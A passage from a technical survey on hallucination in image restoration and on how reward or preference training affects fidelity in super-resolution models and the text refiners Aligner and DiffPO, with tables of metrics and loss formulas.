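A more serious difficulty is that entropy measures how much the errors vary, not how large they are. A restorer that returned Y/2 + 5 would be badly wrong every time, yet its uncertainty would also be 0.5. Adding the same birthmark to every face would not increase the uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for unbiased restorers, the mean squared error is never below the uncertainty. High uncertainty therefore implies high error, but error can also be high when uncertainty is low.

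The experiments tested algorithms ranging from older networks to diffusion models on fourfold enlargement of the BSD100 photographs. They also tested diffusion models on inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. In both tasks, no algorithm combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. Among the algorithms closest to that combination, small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty.

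These results fit the theory but don't test it closely. The three quality measures (HyperIQA, LIQE and Q-Align) score the restored picture alone, whereas the theorem compares outputs with the possible originals for each input, and none of the experiments counted invented details. Entropy is also very hard to estimate for whole images, as *CHEM* (2025) points out, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound computed from the covariance of the errors. This choice accounts for part of the strong relation they found between uncertainty and squared error. In a supplementary test, they estimated entropy directly on patches of 9 × 9 pixels and found the same trends.

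### Details that the input can't rule out

A restorer can invent detail even when it uses no randomness, and *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves that it often has to. The paper defines hallucination as "detail transfer", in which the restorer receives a damaged version of an image x and returns a realistic image close to x plus a false detail.

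The striped row from earlier shows why this happens. Suppose a restorer always returns 10, 30, 10, 30 for the blurred input. This output is realistic, and blurring it gives exactly the input. But if the original was 30, 10, 30, 10, every stripe is in the wrong place.

Iagaru and colleagues turn this into a limit that applies to every restoration method. For any input, they find the largest distance between two realistic images that could have produced it. If a restorer's outputs are realistic and fit the input, no invented detail can be larger than this distance. If its outputs for that input also vary little, it will invent smaller details on at least one of the possible originals. Only a better measurement, which leaves fewer possible originals, can lower the limit.

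The researchers can estimate that distance without the ground truth. They search a collection of example images for those that fit the input, then measure how far apart those images are. The estimate tends to be too low because a finite collection will miss some possibilities.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a study that used AI to shorten brain scans. Image quality was unchanged or better in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, the artefacts could have been mistaken for signs of disease in places where other scans found no lesion.

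### Content that people notice as wrong

*Hallucination Score* (Ren, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its two-part definition of hallucination in super-resolution on human perception. Anything in the restored image that couldn't plausibly have been present in the small input is a hallucination. Content that differs from the original is also a hallucination, to the extent that people can recognize it as anomalous. Feathers on a stone wall or a distorted face would count heavily. Blur would not count, and a different but natural-looking texture might not either.

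One objection to equating hallucination with entropy is that entropy doesn't separate wrong details that people would judge very differently. A changed pattern of leaves and a changed face might add the same amount of entropy, but most viewers would mind the face far more. A second objection is that entropy is hard to estimate in practice.

This definition seems better for holiday photographs, since it matches what users would complain about. It suits brain scans less well, where a false lesion is dangerous because it looks like something that belongs there. Iagaru and colleagues call hallucination a fuzzy concept and leave the boundary to experts in each application, and a general definition probably can't be more specific than that.

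Ren and colleagues turned their definition into a measure by writing instructions for GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text. GPT-4o receives the small input, the restored image and the original, then returns a score with a short explanation. A score of 1 means several severe hallucinations and 5 means none. The researchers instructed the model not to penalize blur or missing detail.

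To check the scores, they asked 11 people to rate 276 restored images on the same scale, 92 from each of three diffusion-based restorers (PASD, SeeSR and StableSR). GPT-4o's distance from the average human score was within the range of the individual raters' distances. The comparison slightly favoured the humans, because each rater's score contributed to that average and GPT-4o's didn't.

The rank correlation between GPT-4o and the human average was 0.54. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank the images in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Ren and colleagues caution that a correlation from fewer than 500 images indicates a trend more than an exact value.

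Hallucination Score doesn't penalise blur, so the best scores go to blurry images that few people would want. On 3,000 test images, bicubic enlargement, which just blends neighbouring pixels, averaged 4.67 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for StableSR and 2.99 for SeeSR. The order reversed on MUSIQ, a no-reference quality measure where higher is better, with bicubic scoring about 20, StableSR 66 and SeeSR 69. Hallucination Score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of image quality.

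### Questions from both images

A single score from 1 to 5 doesn't show how much each error contributed to it. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) builds its score from many small questions about the original and the restored image. It also defines hallucination more broadly, as losing or altering something in the original or adding something the original doesn't support.

The method uses Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The model first lists visible items in the original image: the scene, objects, text and logos, colours, edges and textures. For each item, it writes a question with a short answer. It then does the same for the restored image, without referring to the first set of questions.

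Next, the program measures how strongly each image supports each answer. It takes the average log-probability the model assigns to the answer's words given the image and the question, then subtracts the average given the question alone. This removes support that comes only from guessing, since a model may assign a high probability to grass being green even without the image.

Suppose the sign in the original reads OPEN, and the restorer has turned it into OVEN. A question drawn from the original asks which word is on the sign, and the answer is OPEN. If the support for OPEN is 6 in the original and 1 in the restored image, the question adds 5 to the forward score, which measures what the restorer lost or changed. A question drawn from the restored image has the answer OVEN. If the support for OVEN is 5 in the restored image and 0.5 in the original, the difference is 4.5. The program subtracts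 a margin of 0.5 to ignore small discrepancies, so this question adds 4 to the reverse score, which measures what the restorer added.

The program averages the contributions over each set of questions and adds the two averages. With ten questions in each set and no other differences, the total would be 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The program ignores questions whose answers have too little support in the image they came from, because the model may have misread that image.

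Both sets of questions are necessary because questions about the original may not reveal an object found only in the restored picture. If a restorer paints a boat onto an empty lake, questions about the water and the trees may get the same answers as before, and only a question drawn from the restored picture would be about the boat.

Ryou and colleagues tested the method on 90 photographs, each restored by six generative methods, for 540 pairs of original and restored images. They recruited 200 people, who each rated 54 pairs for hallucination from 1 to 5, so each pair received about 20 ratings. The instructions told them to ignore differences in sharpness or noise alone. The table gives rank correlations with the average human rating:

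| Measure | What it uses | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | Restored image only | −0.008 |
| LPIPS | Network features of both images | 0.083 |
| PSNR | Pixel differences | 0.162 |
| CLIP | Features from a network trained on images and captions | 0.282 |
| Direct rating by Qwen3-VL | Both images | 0.497 |
| Hallucination Score prompt with Qwen3-VL | Both images and the small input | 0.543 |
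| VHA, forward questions only | Both images | 0.516 |
| VHA, reverse questions only | Both images | 0.465 |
| VHA, both sets | Both images | 0.618 |

MUSIQ's scores had almost no relation to how much people thought the restorer had invented. This is partly because all six restorers produce fairly sharp pictures and the raters were told to disregard sharpness. Still, a high score for quality is no evidence that the content is right. PSNR, which compares the restored image with the original, did only slightly better, probably because a wrong letter on a sign changes few pixels.

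VHA's lead over the Hallucination Score prompt is modest. Ryou and colleagues ran both with Qwen3-VL, so the comparison doesn't cover the GPT-4o version that Ren and colleagues built. Ryou and colleagues also compared settings for VHA on the same 540 pairs, which slightly favours the settings they chose. But the correlation stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 when they changed any one threshold, so tuning can't account for the whole lead.

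Most of the agreement with people came from questions about scenes, objects and text, which reached 0.539 on their own. Adding questions about colour, edges and texture improved the result, although these reached only 0.204 on their own.

VHA takes about 101 seconds for each pair of images, so Ryou and colleagues trained a small network, VHA+, to predict its scores directly from the two images. VHA+ takes 17 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use in training restoration models. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.659, higher than VHA's.

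### Planting false details

Human ratings are an unreliable reference for small errors. In *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), two experts marked hallucinated regions in 50 images, and their agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team solved this by creating the hallucinations themselves, so they knew exactly where each one was.

Hallucinations in restored images can be intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the damaged input, so damaging the restored image again doesn't reproduce that input. Anyone who knows how the damage works can check for this. An extrinsic hallucination fits the input but is still wrong, such as a striped row with its stripes in the wrong places. Detecting one requires the original image or knowledge of the subject.

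HalluGen uses a diffusion model that restores brain scans step by step. Normally, each step also adjusts the picture to fit the damaged input. To create an intrinsic hallucination, HalluGen reverses this adjustment in a few small patches, so that they fit the input less well. To create an extrinsic one, it keeps fitting the picture to the input but makes the patches differ from the original undamaged scan. In both cases, the diffusion model keeps the result looking like a real scan.

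Kim and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,450 brain images: an ordinary restoration, one with intrinsic hallucinations and one with extrinsic hallucinations. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from the ordinary restorations were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet inside the altered patches, the overlap between tissue regions in the restored and original images fell from 0.86 to about 0.36. The images with extrinsic hallucinations fitted the damaged input better than the ordinary restorations did, with an error of 0.003 compared with 0.006.

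They then tested whether standard full-reference measures could detect the planted errors. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated image as worse than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column covers 300 outputs of real restorers that the researchers labelled by hand.

| Measure | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Real outputs |
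|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| DISTS | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 features | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

LPIPS and a similar measure, DISTS, performed close to chance even though both compare images with the original. MS-SSIM, which compares structure at several scales, detected most intrinsic hallucinations but usually scored the image with extrinsic hallucinations higher than the clean version.

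One cause is averaging over the whole image. A 20 × 20 pixel patch covers only 0.6% of a 256 × 256 image, so even a serious error there barely changes the average. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) gives the same reason for examining images locally. SHAFE, Kim and colleagues' proposed measure, compares the images patch by patch and gives the most weight to the patches that differ most. It worked well on planted errors with every set of features they tried. On real outputs, SHAFE did much better than PSNR when it used DINOv3 features but no better when it used ResNet50 features, so the weighting alone isn't enough.

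All these measures need the original, which exists only in experiments. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) separates visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot in the restored image alone, from details that look plausible until someone compares them with the original. Kim and colleagues trained a network to detect hallucinations using only the restored image and the damaged input. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for the outputs of real restorers. A detector like this can warn a radiologist that a scan may contain invented detail, but it will miss some of the errors that fit the input, and it can't recover the original detail.

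## What happens when image restorers are trained on quality scores

Researchers now train image restorers on quality scores, much as developers train language models on human preferences. In these experiments the original photograph is available, so anyone can measure how much accuracy the restorer loses as its score rises. No equally direct test exists for text. Unlike refinement-based alignment, though, this training changes the model.

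### From many restorations to a ranking

In *DP2O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two super-resolution models built on text-to-image generators. One uses Stable Diffusion 2 (SD2) and has 0.8 billion parameters, and the other uses FLUX and has 12 billion. Both start from random noise, so they restore the same small picture differently each time.

The method turns this variation into training data. For each of 30,000 images, an unchanged copy of the model makes up to 64 restorations, and nine automatic measures score each one. Three are full-reference measures (LPIPS, TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR), and the other six, including MUSIQ, are no-reference measures. Wu and colleagues left out PSNR because they consider it a poor guide to how good a picture looks. For each measure, the program rescales the scores so that the best restoration of a given picture gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The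 reward is then

R = ½ × (average of the full-reference scores) + ½ × (average of the no-reference scores)

Because the reward is an average, quality can make up for inaccuracy. A restoration that averages 0.3 on the full-reference measures and 1 on the others earns 0.65. One that averages 0.7 and 0.5 earns only 0.6, even though it is closer to the original.

Next, the program pairs high-ranked restorations with low-ranked ones. For SD2, it pairs each of the top 8 of 32 restorations with each of the bottom 8, which gives 64 pairs per picture. For FLUX, it does the same with the top 4 and bottom 4 of 64, which gives 16 pairs.

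Training uses a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models. The program adds noise to both pictures in a pair, then compares how well the model in training (θ) and the unchanged copy (ref) predict that noise. If e is the squared prediction error, w the preferred picture and l the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(β[(e_ref(w) − e_θ(w)) − (e_ref(l) − e_θ(l))])

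The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (here 5,000) sets how strongly small differences count. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the error on the preferred picture by 0.0002 and raises it on the rejected one by the same amount, the loss drops to 0.13. Pairs with a large difference in reward count for more. The original photograph affects this loss only through the ranking.

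### Better scores, mixed accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested the models before and after training on 100 artificially damaged pictures and on RealSR, a collection of real photographs taken at different focal lengths:

| Measure | SD2, artificial damage | FLUX, artificial damage | SD2, RealSR | FLUX, RealSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 71.66 → 74.87 | 72.28 → 75.06 | 70.44 → 73.16 | 69.60 → 72.77 |
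| PSNR (higher is better) | 22.46 → 21.48 | 21.26 → 21.27 | 23.61 → 22.49 | 23.58 → 23.49 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.5449 → 0.5259 | 0.5158 → 0.5143 | 0.6566 → 0.6500 | 0.6594 → 0.6590 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.4332 → 0.4268 | 0.4260 → 0.4187 | 0.4146 → 0.4045 | 0.4004 → 0.4024 |
| TOPIQ-FR (higher is better) | 0.4336 → 0.4396 | 0.4364 → 0.4489 | 0.4756 → 0.4656 | 0.4824 → 0.4867 |
| AFINE-FR (lower is better) | −1.143 → −0.896 | −1.016 → −0.834 | −0.658 → −0.333 | −0.592 → −0.610 |

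MUSIQ rose by about three points in every test. SD2 lost about 1 dB of PSNR, or roughly 25% more squared error on the artificial damage and 29% more on RealSR. FLUX lost almost no PSNR. AFINE-FR got worse in three of the four tests even though it was part of the reward, with twice the weight of any single no-reference measure. Gains on the other measures outweighed this decline.

In *FoA-SR*, Algarni and Ju (2026) measured the same models again on RealSR and found a similar split. SD2 lost 0.90 dB and FLUX gained 0.05 dB, while MUSIQ scores rose for both.

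People also preferred the trained models, in 67.5% of comparisons for SD2 and 69.5% for FLUX. Ten participants judged 20 scenes for each model. They saw the damaged picture and the two restorations but not the original, so they could not notice a wrong detail if it fitted the damaged picture.

Training improved some of the content. In one photograph of dice, the untrained FLUX model turned two sixes into nines, and the trained model restored the sixes. Wu and colleagues picked this example themselves, but it shows that a restored image can score higher and also be more accurate.

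### Where a free gain comes from

FLUX could gain quality with almost no loss of PSNR because it was still short of the theoretical bound. On RealSR, the older restorer SeeSR beat the untrained FLUX model on both PSNR (25.15 against 23.58) and MUSIQ (69.82 against 69.60), so FLUX had room to improve. None of the six existing restorers in the comparison beat the untrained SD2 model on both measures, and SD2 did lose accuracy in training. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results match the theory's prediction.

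Part of the gain may come from reducing randomness. When Wu and colleagues restored each RealSR picture ten times, training cut the standard deviation of FLUX's MUSIQ scores from 2.15 to 0.93. In the one-number example, posterior sampling had more error than an equally realistic restorer that added no random noise. A model that learns to avoid bad random samples might reduce its error in the same way. But SD2's PSNR fell even though its outputs also became more consistent.

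A higher MUSIQ score also isn't the same as higher perceptual quality, because MUSIQ rates one picture at a time. If every restoration scored higher than real photographs do, an observer could use the score to tell restorations from photographs. In practice, MUSIQ and perceptual quality can move in opposite directions. *GDPO-SR* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used preference training on a single-step restorer. On 3,000 artificially damaged pictures, MUSIQ improved from 68.20 to 68.80, while FID, which compares sets of pictures, worsened from 25.16 to 26.44.

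### One model, several rewards

Wu and colleagues show example images from models trained on three versions of their reward. The model trained only on full-reference measures smoothed away detail, while training only on no-reference measures led the model to invent it. With the combined reward, the model kept the structure of the original and added realistic texture.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DSPO*, provide numbers for the same comparison. They trained one restorer with four full-reference measures, with four no-reference measures, and with all eight:

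| Reward | PSNR, RealSR | LPIPS, RealSR | MUSIQ, RealSR | PSNR, DRealSR | MUSIQ, DRealSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.15 | 0.2921 | 69.09 | 27.92 | 64.65 |
| Full-reference only | 25.33 | 0.2870 | 67.07 | 28.57 | 62.76 |
| No-reference only | 22.55 | 0.3297 | 70.19 | 25.36 | 68.64 |
| Both | 25.23 | 0.2826 | 69.42 | 27.97 | 65.82 |

The no-reference reward increased squared error by about 80% on both sets of photographs, and on RealSR it raised MUSIQ by only 1.1 points. The combined reward improved all eight measures on both sets, though the gains were small.

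Algarni and Ju trained the same restorer, built on FLUX.2, in two different ways. It started with a PSNR of 22.72 and a MUSIQ of 69.53 on RealSR. Training on full-reference measures changed these scores to 24.86 and 66.64, while training on no-reference measures changed them to 20.91 and 73.09. The no-reference version has roughly 2.5 times the squared error of the full-reference version. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, so the no-reference version lost more accuracy than realism requires.

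For that experiment, Algarni and Ju made four restorations of each of 500 pictures and selected the one that scored highest on each reward. The two selections differed for 78.4% of the pictures, which they take as evidence that the rewards express different preferences. But two random selections from four candidates would differ 75% of the time. The result more naturally suggests that knowing which restoration scored best for looks gave almost no information about which was closest to the original.

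A reward that combines the two kinds of measure also needs suitable weights to balance them well. The reward in *GDPO-SR* combines PSNR with two no-reference measures and gives PSNR more weight in pictures with large smooth areas. With this reward, PSNR on RealSR rose from 25.25 to 25.48 and MUSIQ from 69.06 to 69.42. With fixed equal weights, MUSIQ fell from 69.06 to 68.42. LPIPS and DISTS were slightly better with equal weights, although *GDPO-SR* describes them as worse on every measure.

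They also compared their model with DP2O-SR on RealSR. Their model scored about 3 dB higher on PSNR (25.48 against 22.39) but lower on MUSIQ (69.42 against 73.24). The two methods start from different restorers, so the reward can't account for the whole difference.

Training on rankings of whole pictures can also reinforce false details, because a restoration with a false detail in one corner can still win if it is sharper almost everywhere else. Cai and colleagues therefore divided each picture into objects and ranked the versions of each object separately. Ten professionals did the ranking for 2,500 regions. They also marked computer-written captions that didn't match the damaged picture, and the restorer used those captions as descriptions of what to avoid. In later comparisons, people preferred the trained restorer's pictures to the untrained one's 75.6% of the time on RealSR and 73.6%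 on DRealSR.

### Rewards that use the damaged picture

A no-reference measure can't detect that a restorer has turned a tiger into a cat if the cat looks good. Full-reference measures, by contrast, penalize a natural-looking blade of grass for being a few pixels out of place. *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a reward model that takes the restoration and the damaged picture as input, but not the original.

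To train it, the researchers collected human rankings. Each annotator saw a damaged picture and four sharp versions of it, drawn from the outputs of eight restorers and the original photograph. The researchers asked annotators to consider whether each version had added, removed or changed objects and whether it looked natural, then give one overall ranking. At least three people ranked each group. After discarding unreliable cases, the researchers had 4,699 groups, or 18,796 ranked pictures.

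The rankings measure preference, which is not quite the same as accuracy. The restorer LucidFlux won 14.2% of its comparisons with the original photograph.

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL, which VHA also uses, to reproduce the rankings. On 200 test groups, this reward model agreed with human preferences 85.0% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (84.7%). Agreement was 62.5% for LPIPS, 60.9% for MUSIQ and 41.8% for PSNR. When the groups included outputs from two restorers absent from the training data, the reward model's agreement was 80.2%, and the annotators' was 81.8%.

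The next step was to train the untrained FLUX model from DP2O-SR with this reward. The full reward had three equally weighted parts: the new model's score, a penalty for high LPIPS, and a no-reference quality score called DeQA. The results on RealSR were:

| Model | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 24.42 | 0.3376 | 68.70 |
| FLUX trained with DP2O-SR | 24.51 | 0.3259 | 72.42 |
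| FLUX trained with the RefReward-SR reward | 24.68 | 0.3202 | 71.70 |
| The same, without the LPIPS penalty | – | 0.4026 | 74.55 |

A model trained to score well with a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so Song and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare restorations of 20 pictures. Their model won 72.7% of its comparisons, DP2O-SR's FLUX model won 67.1%, and the untrained model won 60.2%. Song's model had a lower MUSIQ score than DP2O-SR's.

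The last row of the table, which matters most for fidelity, shows the results of training without the LPIPS penalty, the only part of the reward that used the original. Quality scores rose, but the restorations were much further from the originals than the untrained model's were, even though the reward model still compared each restoration with the damaged picture. Song and colleagues say that this version kept only a rough match in content.

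When the new reward model was removed instead, the full-reference measures barely changed and MUSIQ rose to 73.48, but the example pictures contained twisted structures and altered objects. So the reward model seems to catch errors that the other two parts miss.

Even a perfect judge of this kind can't reliably catch extrinsic hallucinations, the false details that fit the damaged picture.

Other groups have adopted similar rewards. *OARS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the change from the damaged picture to the restored one, and adjusts the balance between preserving content and improving appearance according to the quality of the input. *RelayVSR* (2026), a paper on video restoration, describes another method, LucidNFT, which combines a reward for appearance with one for faithfulness to the damaged picture.

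### Training against invented detail

Researchers can also put a measure of hallucination directly into the training. Ryou and colleagues did this with VHA+, their fast network for predicting how much a restoration has lost or invented. They added its score and MUSIQ to the normal training of a restorer called VOSR. (Lower VHA and VHA+ scores mean less hallucination.)

| Measure | RealSR | DRealSR |
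|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 23.77 → 24.29 | 25.44 → 25.83 |
| MUSIQ | 70.00 → 70.98 | 65.80 → 66.97 |
| VHA+ | 0.9283 → 0.6413 | 0.9781 → 0.6473 |
| VHA | 1.0190 → 0.9494 | 0.7516 → 0.7161 |

Every measure they reported improved on both sets, so by these numbers hallucination fell without any loss of quality. But the size of the reduction is uncertain. VHA+, which the restorer trained on, fell by about a third, while the slower VHA, which VHA+ was built to imitate, fell by only 5 to 7%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore be specific to VHA+. Ryou and colleagues collected human ratings only for VOSR as it was before this training.

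*Hallucination Score* reports larger reductions on a measure that wasn't itself the training target. GPT-4o's ratings are too slow and expensive to train on directly, so the researchers rewarded similarity between the original and the restoration in the features of DINO, a network that recognizes image content. They added a small MUSIQ term to prevent blur. The table gives the results for two restorers, with GPT-4o's hallucination score running from 1 (severe) to 5 (none):

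| Restorer and test set | Hallucination score | MUSIQ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeSR, artificial damage | 2.99 → 3.85 | 68.67 → 70.33 | 23.68 → 23.02 |
| PASD, artificial damage | 2.54 → 3.74 | 65.54 → 70.21 | 23.55 → 22.52 |
| SeeSR, RealSR | 2.92 → 3.69 | 69.81 → 69.54 | 25.15 → 23.87 |
| PASD, RealSR | 2.89 → 3.52 | 62.52 → 68.98 | 25.75 → 23.45 |

Hallucination fell in all four tests, and quality rose or fell only slightly. PSNR dropped by 0.7 to 2.3 dB, which means the restorations became less accurate pixel by pixel. LPIPS improved in every test, which means their visual features became closer to those of the originals. This trade-off is probably good for someone who wants the right word on a sign.

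The choice of features made a large difference. Using only DINO's last layer, with no MUSIQ term, raised SeeSR's hallucination score to 4.25 (higher is better) but lowered its MUSIQ score to 31.72, because the model avoided wrong details by producing blurry images.

Another experiment replaced the DINO features with squared error and kept a MUSIQ term. In one version, SeeSR's PSNR rose from 23.68 to 25.63 and its MUSIQ from 68.67 to 75.0, so it improved on both the accuracy and the appearance that the reward measured. But its hallucination score, where lower is worse, fell from 2.99 to 1.61, the worst in the experiment. The choice of reward therefore determines which errors training discourages, as well as the balance between accuracy and appearance. An error that no part of the reward measures can grow even while the restorer improves on every part.

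## How text refiners are trained and what keeps them close to the draft

Unlike the image restorers in the preceding experiments, which learned from scores, text refiners such as Aligner and DiffPO learn from pairs made up of a draft and the text that should replace it. Whether such a refiner keeps a draft's claims therefore depends largely on how much of each draft remains in the replacements it was trained on.

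### Aligner learns from corrections

To build Aligner's training set, Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions, generated answers with several open models, and then obtained corrections of those answers. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The team left an answer unchanged if it already met their principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which may account for the rest. The final set had 50,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and a correction.

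The instructions for GPT-4 and Llama2 required them to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, without adding outside information or writing a new answer. However, the worked example in the instructions replaces almost every sentence of an answer about revenge. Human annotators first wrote a harmless version, then a correction that was also helpful.

If x is the prompt, a the draft and c the correction, the loss is

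L = −E[log μ(c | a, x)]

Here μ is the probability that the refiner gives the correction after reading the prompt and the whole draft. Suppose a corrector changes "about a fifth" to "a tenth" in the newsletter draft and nothing else. Most of the target is then a copy of the draft, so a refiner that is unlikely to copy the sentence about the sun has a higher loss. Only the corrections keep the refiner close to the draft, because the same formula would have trained it to cut that sentence if the corrector had cut it.

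Before this training, the refiner goes through a warm-up in which the target is the draft itself, so it first learns to copy and must then learn when to depart from the draft. Ji and colleagues tried warm-up sets of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data. Warm-up improved the final helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but they found it hard to say which proportion was best.

### What Aligner changes in practice

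Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on the answers of 11 base models. For empathy, helpfulness and harmlessness, the percentages are net win rates: the share of comparisons that the revision won against the draft, minus the share that it lost. GPT-4 and human annotators did the judging. The table gives some of the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Base model | Empathy | Helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Harmlessness (BeaverTails) | TruthfulQA |
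|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +27.7% | +18.6% | +25.8% | −1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +25.6% | +9.3% | +9.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | +90.4% | +58.4% | +30.3% | +2.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | +99.4% | +34.9% | +47.0% | +11.8% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +95.0% | +5.2% | +2.4% | +9.1% |
| Average of all 11 | +82.5% | +27.6% | +21.2% | +4.0% |

The paper's headline figure, an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%, is the mean of the gains on the empathy test and a test on dialogue summaries. The average gain on the two datasets that measured helpfulness directly was 21.9%.

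TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, designed to elicit common false beliefs. Ji and colleagues conclude from the results that Aligner does not increase hallucination, but the results show only that it did not make answers to questions of this kind less truthful on average. It helped some of the weaker models quite a lot. GPT-4's small loss (−1.2%) could be chance. Ji and colleagues don't explain the scoring, but if the figure is a change in the share of truthful answers, it amounts to about ten questions.

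TruthfulQA can't detect when a revision drops a true claim. A revision can pass even if it says less than the draft or replaces it with a different true answer. The questions also come without notes from the user, so a refiner has no chance to misreport them. A test like this would miss a revision that dropped the sun from the compost answer.

The pairwise judge sees the draft as the rival answer, but it is instructed to choose the better answer, not to identify what the revision left out. Some of the paper's examples show how much a revision can change. In one, a parent complains that a daughter watched YouTube against the rules. Alpaca-7B's draft recommends taking away her tablet privileges, and Aligner's revision recommends a conversation "instead of taking away her tablet privileges". In another, a user is proud of having built a shelf from odd parts, and the draft offers help with any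 concerns, such as stability or durability. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner keeps a general offer of help but cuts the mention of stability and durability. It also adds an assurance that the shelf will be sturdy and functional, which neither the user nor the draft gave any reason to believe.

Both come from the empathy test, where Aligner made its largest gains. The revised tablet advice may well be better, and a judge could reasonably prefer it, but it is the opposite of the draft's advice. The shelf revision repeats the compost revision's fault of turning a doubt into a reassurance.

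Average lengths give a rough lower limit on how much text changed. Claude 2's answers grew from 26.5 units to 89.7 (the paper doesn't specify whether these are words or tokens), so on average at least 63 units of the revised answer were new. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers shrank from 285.8 to 210.4, so on average at least 75 units were removed. These changes are much larger than "as few changes as possible", the instruction used in about half of the training examples, though the text added to Claude's answers may be useful and the text cut from Llama's may have been padding.

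Ji and colleagues measured closeness to the draft in one experiment, on Aligner's internal workings. They found a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to correcting as opposed to copying. Adding more of it made the refiner change more, and subtracting it made the refiner copy. They counted token insertions, deletions and replacements and divided the total by the draft's length. The result rose almost linearly with the adjustment (R² about 0.93). This adjustment could be used to control fidelity, much like the lookahead in image restoration. But edit distance is a poor measure of how much the content changes, because deleting the word "not" counts as one edit, while rephrasing a paragraph without changing its meaning might count as fifty.

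### DiffPO learns from better answers

Chen and colleagues built their pairs from separate answers to the same prompt, without any corrections. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, six models each wrote an answer: two versions of Llama-3-8B, two of Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The reward model ArmoRM scored all six. The highest-scoring answer became the target and the other five became drafts, and the refiner learned to turn each draft into the target.

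They call the ranked answers a trajectory, but the six models wrote them independently, and none is a revision of another. If one answer mentioned the extra sun and the winning answer didn't, the pair trains the refiner to leave the sun out, even though nobody decided to remove it.

The refiner trains on two losses. With b for the winning answer, a for one of the others and i for the position of a token (a word or part of a word), they are

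L_AR = −Σᵢ log π_θ(bᵢ | b₁…bᵢ₋₁, x)

L_Con = Σᵢ KL( π_θ⁻(· | b₁…bᵢ₋₁, x) ‖ π_θ(· | a₁…aᵢ₋₁, x) )

L = L_AR + ω L_Con, with ω = 1,000

L_AR is ordinary training to write the winning answer from the prompt, and it doesn't use the draft. L_Con compares two of the refiner's predictions for the same position, one made after the beginning of the winning answer and the other after the beginning of the draft. Training pushes the second prediction towards the first, which the program treats as fixed (θ⁻).

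Suppose each word is a token and the compost revision had won. The draft begins "The beds with the", and the revision begins "Our new compost raised the". The refiner therefore learns to predict, after "The beds with the", what would follow "Our new compost raised", which makes another "the" more likely. Two independent answers rarely have corresponding words in the same positions.

The idea makes more sense in parallel decoding, where Chen and colleagues found it. *CLLMs* (2024) used a similar loss to speed up this process, in which a model guesses a whole passage and then updates every token at once, each based on the tokens before it in the current guess. The intermediate guesses are all attempts at the same passage, so their positions correspond.

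DiffPO also uses parallel decoding to produce its revisions, with the draft as the starting guess. The first token depends only on the prompt, so it is final after one pass. The second depends only on the prompt and the first token, so it is final after two passes, and so on. Once the text stops changing, it is exactly what the model would have written by choosing the most probable token each time. *CLLMs* gives this result, and *XPress* (2026) restates it, adding that a passage of B tokens needs at most B passes. The draft affects the number of passes but not the final text.

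If DiffPO ran this process to the end, nothing of the draft would remain, and the output would be the refiner's own answer to the prompt. Stopping early or including the draft in the prompt, as Aligner does, would keep some of the draft's influence. Chen and colleagues don't specify a stopping rule or say whether the prompt contains the draft.

Refining the AlpacaEval drafts one 32-token block at a time took 3,471 seconds, while using a single block of 256 tokens took 7,520. If the number of passes per block were fixed, the long block should have been at least as fast, because there were one-eighth as many blocks to process. The long block therefore probably needed many more passes, as it would if the program kept going until the text stopped changing.

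### Is the deviation "easily controlled"?

Chen and colleagues argue that their training serves the usual objective of alignment, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the base model. They write the probability of a final answer y as

π*(y | x) = π_DiffPO(y | y′, x) · π_ref(y′ | x)

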